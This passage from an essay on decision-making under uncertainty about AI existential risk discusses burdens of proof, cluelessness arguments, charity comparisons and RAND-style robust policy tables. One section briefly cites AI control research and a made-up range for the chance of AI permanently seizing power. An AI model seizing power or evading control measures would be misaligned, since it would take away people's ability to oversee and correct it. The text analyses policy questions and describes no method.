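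One objection is that estimates of AI risk lack objective evidence. Price answers that the engineers who warned NASA not to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. He admits that those engineers had designed the part that failed, while AI researchers have a less direct connection to a machine that nobody has built yet. Another objection is that a low threshold for unacceptable risk would prohibit almost anything. Price thinks this is reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny.

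Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He thinks people who want to dismiss the danger should have to meet a much higher standard of proof than people who raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the heavier burden on whoever wants to restrict AI. These rules conflict less than they seem to, because studying a risk costs far less than restricting a technology. If the loss rises a thousandfold but the cost of the measure does too, the break-even probability returns to 1%. Price's argument is therefore a good reason to study the danger, but it doesn't by itself justify an expensive law. A law might also increase the risk of catastrophe, and his lower standard of proof applies to that danger too.

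### When an action might make things worse

So far the official has known that the measure works. Suppose instead that it might remove a tenth of the risk or add a twentieth to it, and that she has no idea how likely each effect is.

| Probability of the loss without the measure | Net result if it removes a tenth | Net result if it adds a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +1 | −2 |
| 20% | +19 | −11 |

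Under unanimity, even an exact figure for the risk would no longer help her. A higher risk only makes both the possible gain and the possible harm larger, so she still has no preference whether the risk is 2% or 20%, which philosophers call cluelessness.

In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves distinguished a mild kind of cluelessness about long-run effects from a more serious kind. The mild kind covers acts like leaving home a minute later, which could change who meets whom and eventually alter history. People have no reason to expect a good change rather than a bad one, so they can ignore the possibility. The serious kind, complex cluelessness, arises when people have some reasons to expect good long-run effects and others to expect bad ones, and can't tell how to weigh them.

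Mogensen applies this to a choice between two charities. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. Later effects complicate what would otherwise be an easy choice. Saving children may increase the population, or may reduce it because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. A larger population might produce more inventions or do more damage to the environment. Any of these changes could slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction.

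A slight change in the probability of extinction can outweigh the life a donation saves, because so many future lives may be at stake. Mogensen cites a projection by Nick Bostrom that implies at least 10^16 future lives, which Bostrom considers conservative. Suppose a donation saves one child and changes the probability of extinction by up to 10^-15 in either direction (an invented figure). The expected long-run effect is then between −10 and +10 lives, and the total is between −9 and +11. Under unanimity, a donor who cares only about the total good doesn't have to prefer bed nets to treats.

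Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, and he doesn't advise donors to stop funding bed nets. But he says he can't find a decision theory that supports those rankings without understating how uncertain the long run is. He also admits he can't prove that a reasonable person's range of estimates for an action's total effect must include both good and bad values, and he relies on readers finding this intuitive. He expects the same problem to affect projects that aim directly at preventing extinction, because there is so little evidence that they work.

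### Greaves and MacAskill against DiGiovanni

Greaves herself, writing with William MacAskill, thinks the case for such projects withstands the problem. Their figure of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would prevent an AI catastrophe doesn't require an exact estimate of the risk. Removing a hundredth of a 0.1% risk gives 1 in 100,000, and so does removing a ten-thousandth of a 10% risk. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, the spending would save 80,000 of them on average, at $12,500 each, which is nearly three times GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life with bed nets. Including Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives lowers the cost to one cent per life.

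They also consider whether imprecise credences would undermine this argument. In a passage that DiGiovanni (2025) quotes in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, they say that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one implying that work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who also wrote *Should you go with your best guess?*, thinks they greatly underestimate how badly such work could backfire. His example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have dangerous goals. It might make AI companies complacent, speed up AI development, or draw people away from better projects. He supposes that the research changes the chance of AI permanently seizing power by between −2 and +1 percentage points. He says he made these numbers up, and that nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

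DiGiovanni's more general argument concerns what he calls unawareness. People have not thought of many ways their actions could affect the distant future, and they have only a vague idea of the others. Even if they know which outcome to avoid, their work may not prevent it, or may cause something else just as bad. MacAskill has suggested that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out on average. In *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni replies that this would require an exact balance, which a single new consideration would upset.

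DiGiovanni cites past discoveries that changed whether an action seemed to help or harm, and these are a good reason to expect more of them. His ranges show what follows if a reasonable person's probabilities include net harm, but he doesn't show that they must include it. Requiring unanimity also gives outliers unusual power, since one unfavourable probability in the set can prevent a preference that all the others support. A better estimate of the total risk from AI would not settle this dispute, because the dispute is about whether the work helps or harms.

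Richard Yetter Chappell claims that cluelessness about the long run doesn't affect which action we should choose. A person may give some credence to clueless models, on which nobody can predict the long run, and some to models on which good government or education tends to improve it. On his view, the clueless models give no reason to prefer either option, so the choice depends on the other models. As an invented example, suppose someone has 90% credence in a clueless model and 10% in a model on which an action is worth 5 units. If the clueless model counts as zero, the action has an expected value of 0.5 units and she should take it.

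The reply is that a clueless model contributes a range of values rather than zero. If the model's range for the action's value is −10 to +10 units, the weighted total runs from −8.5 to +9.5. The extra 0.5 is a mild sweetening and doesn't produce a preference. *Should you go with your best guess?* gives a similar example about pausing AI development. Someone with no idea whether a pause would reduce existential risk learns that a petition for one has 40,000 signatures instead of 34,000. The extra signatures add slightly to the evidence for a pause, but not enough to make this person favour one.

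Chappell's argument therefore works for people with precise credences, who would assume the possibilities cancel out when they are completely ignorant, but not for people who think ignorance calls for a range of probabilities. Its success depends on the earlier dispute over whether imprecise credences can be rational.

Critics have also looked for choices that unanimity can still decide. One entry in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) challenged DiGiovanni by proposing third actions and mixed actions, such as the coin toss that beat the half measure. Another response, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, calls it "wildly premature" to treat complete cluelessness as settled and stop investigating.

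DiGiovanni's argument applies only to people who choose by the total effect of their actions on everyone. He doesn't conclude that nothing matters, and these people can still care about honesty or compassion. Governments rarely choose by total effect. Most have particular duties to people who are alive now, and an official who sets aside effects she can't predict can still compare policies by their effects on those people.

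### Policies that do acceptably across many models

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for officials who can't agree on probabilities. Analysts use a computer to test each policy against many plausible models, often thousands, rather than settling on one model and calculating the best policy for it, as they ordinarily would. They look for the conditions under which a policy fails badly, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again. They want a policy that does acceptably across most of the models, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

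Analysts often compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best one available under the same conditions. The next table compares the official's measure, which is again certain to remove a tenth of the risk, with two invented policies. Strict limits on AI cost 10 units and remove half of the risk. Monitoring costs 0.2 units and reveals the size of the risk, and the official then chooses the best of the other options.

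| Policy | Regret if the risk is 0.38% | Regret if it is 3% | Regret if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 90 |
| Original measure | 0.6 | 3 | 71 |
| Strict limits | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring, then the best option | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Monitoring does well at every probability considered, so users of this method often recommend plans that change as evidence comes in. Like research into the separate steps of an AI catastrophe, monitoring works only if the answer arrives in time. If it doesn't, monitoring is 0.2 units worse than doing nothing, and its regret at 20% is 90.2.

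If the official can't rely on monitoring, her choice depends on which columns she includes. If she considers only 0.38% and 3%, the original measure has the smallest maximum regret, at 3 units. If she adds 20%, strict limits have the smallest, at 8.1 units. Deciding whether 20% is plausible enough to include is a judgement about probability, even though she doesn't have to say how likely each column is.

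Narayanan and Kapoor give governments similar advice. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", along with a policymaking process that responds faster to new evidence. The original measure fails their test because it loses 1 unit if the risk is zero. It would pass if it had enough other benefits. Suppose the measure is better computer security, which also prevents 1.2 units of harm from ordinary crime. It then gains 0.2 units when the risk is zero and more at every higher probability, so even people who reject all estimates of extinction risk can support it.

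A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. This is a fair demand, since a policy could help at low risk and backfire at high risk, but it is easy to meet and may not be enough. At a risk of 20%, the security measure gains 20.2 units, so it passes both tests, yet it leaves a risk of 18%. Strict limits would gain 90 units at the same starting risk, but they fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test because they lose 10 units if there is no risk.

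Narayanan and Kapoor's test is a good way to choose what to do first, but it rejects any policy that the lowest estimate doesn't justify. A government that used only this test would never adopt strict limits, however high the other estimates were. To defend that result, they need their separate arguments about freedom and the burden of proof. An official who doesn't accept those arguments could adopt the security measure now and then consider adding the limits. The limits would remove half of the remaining risk at a cost of 10 units, so they are worth adding if the original risk was above about 2.2%. That threshold falls between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts' higher one, so for this more costly decision she does need to know which group to believe.
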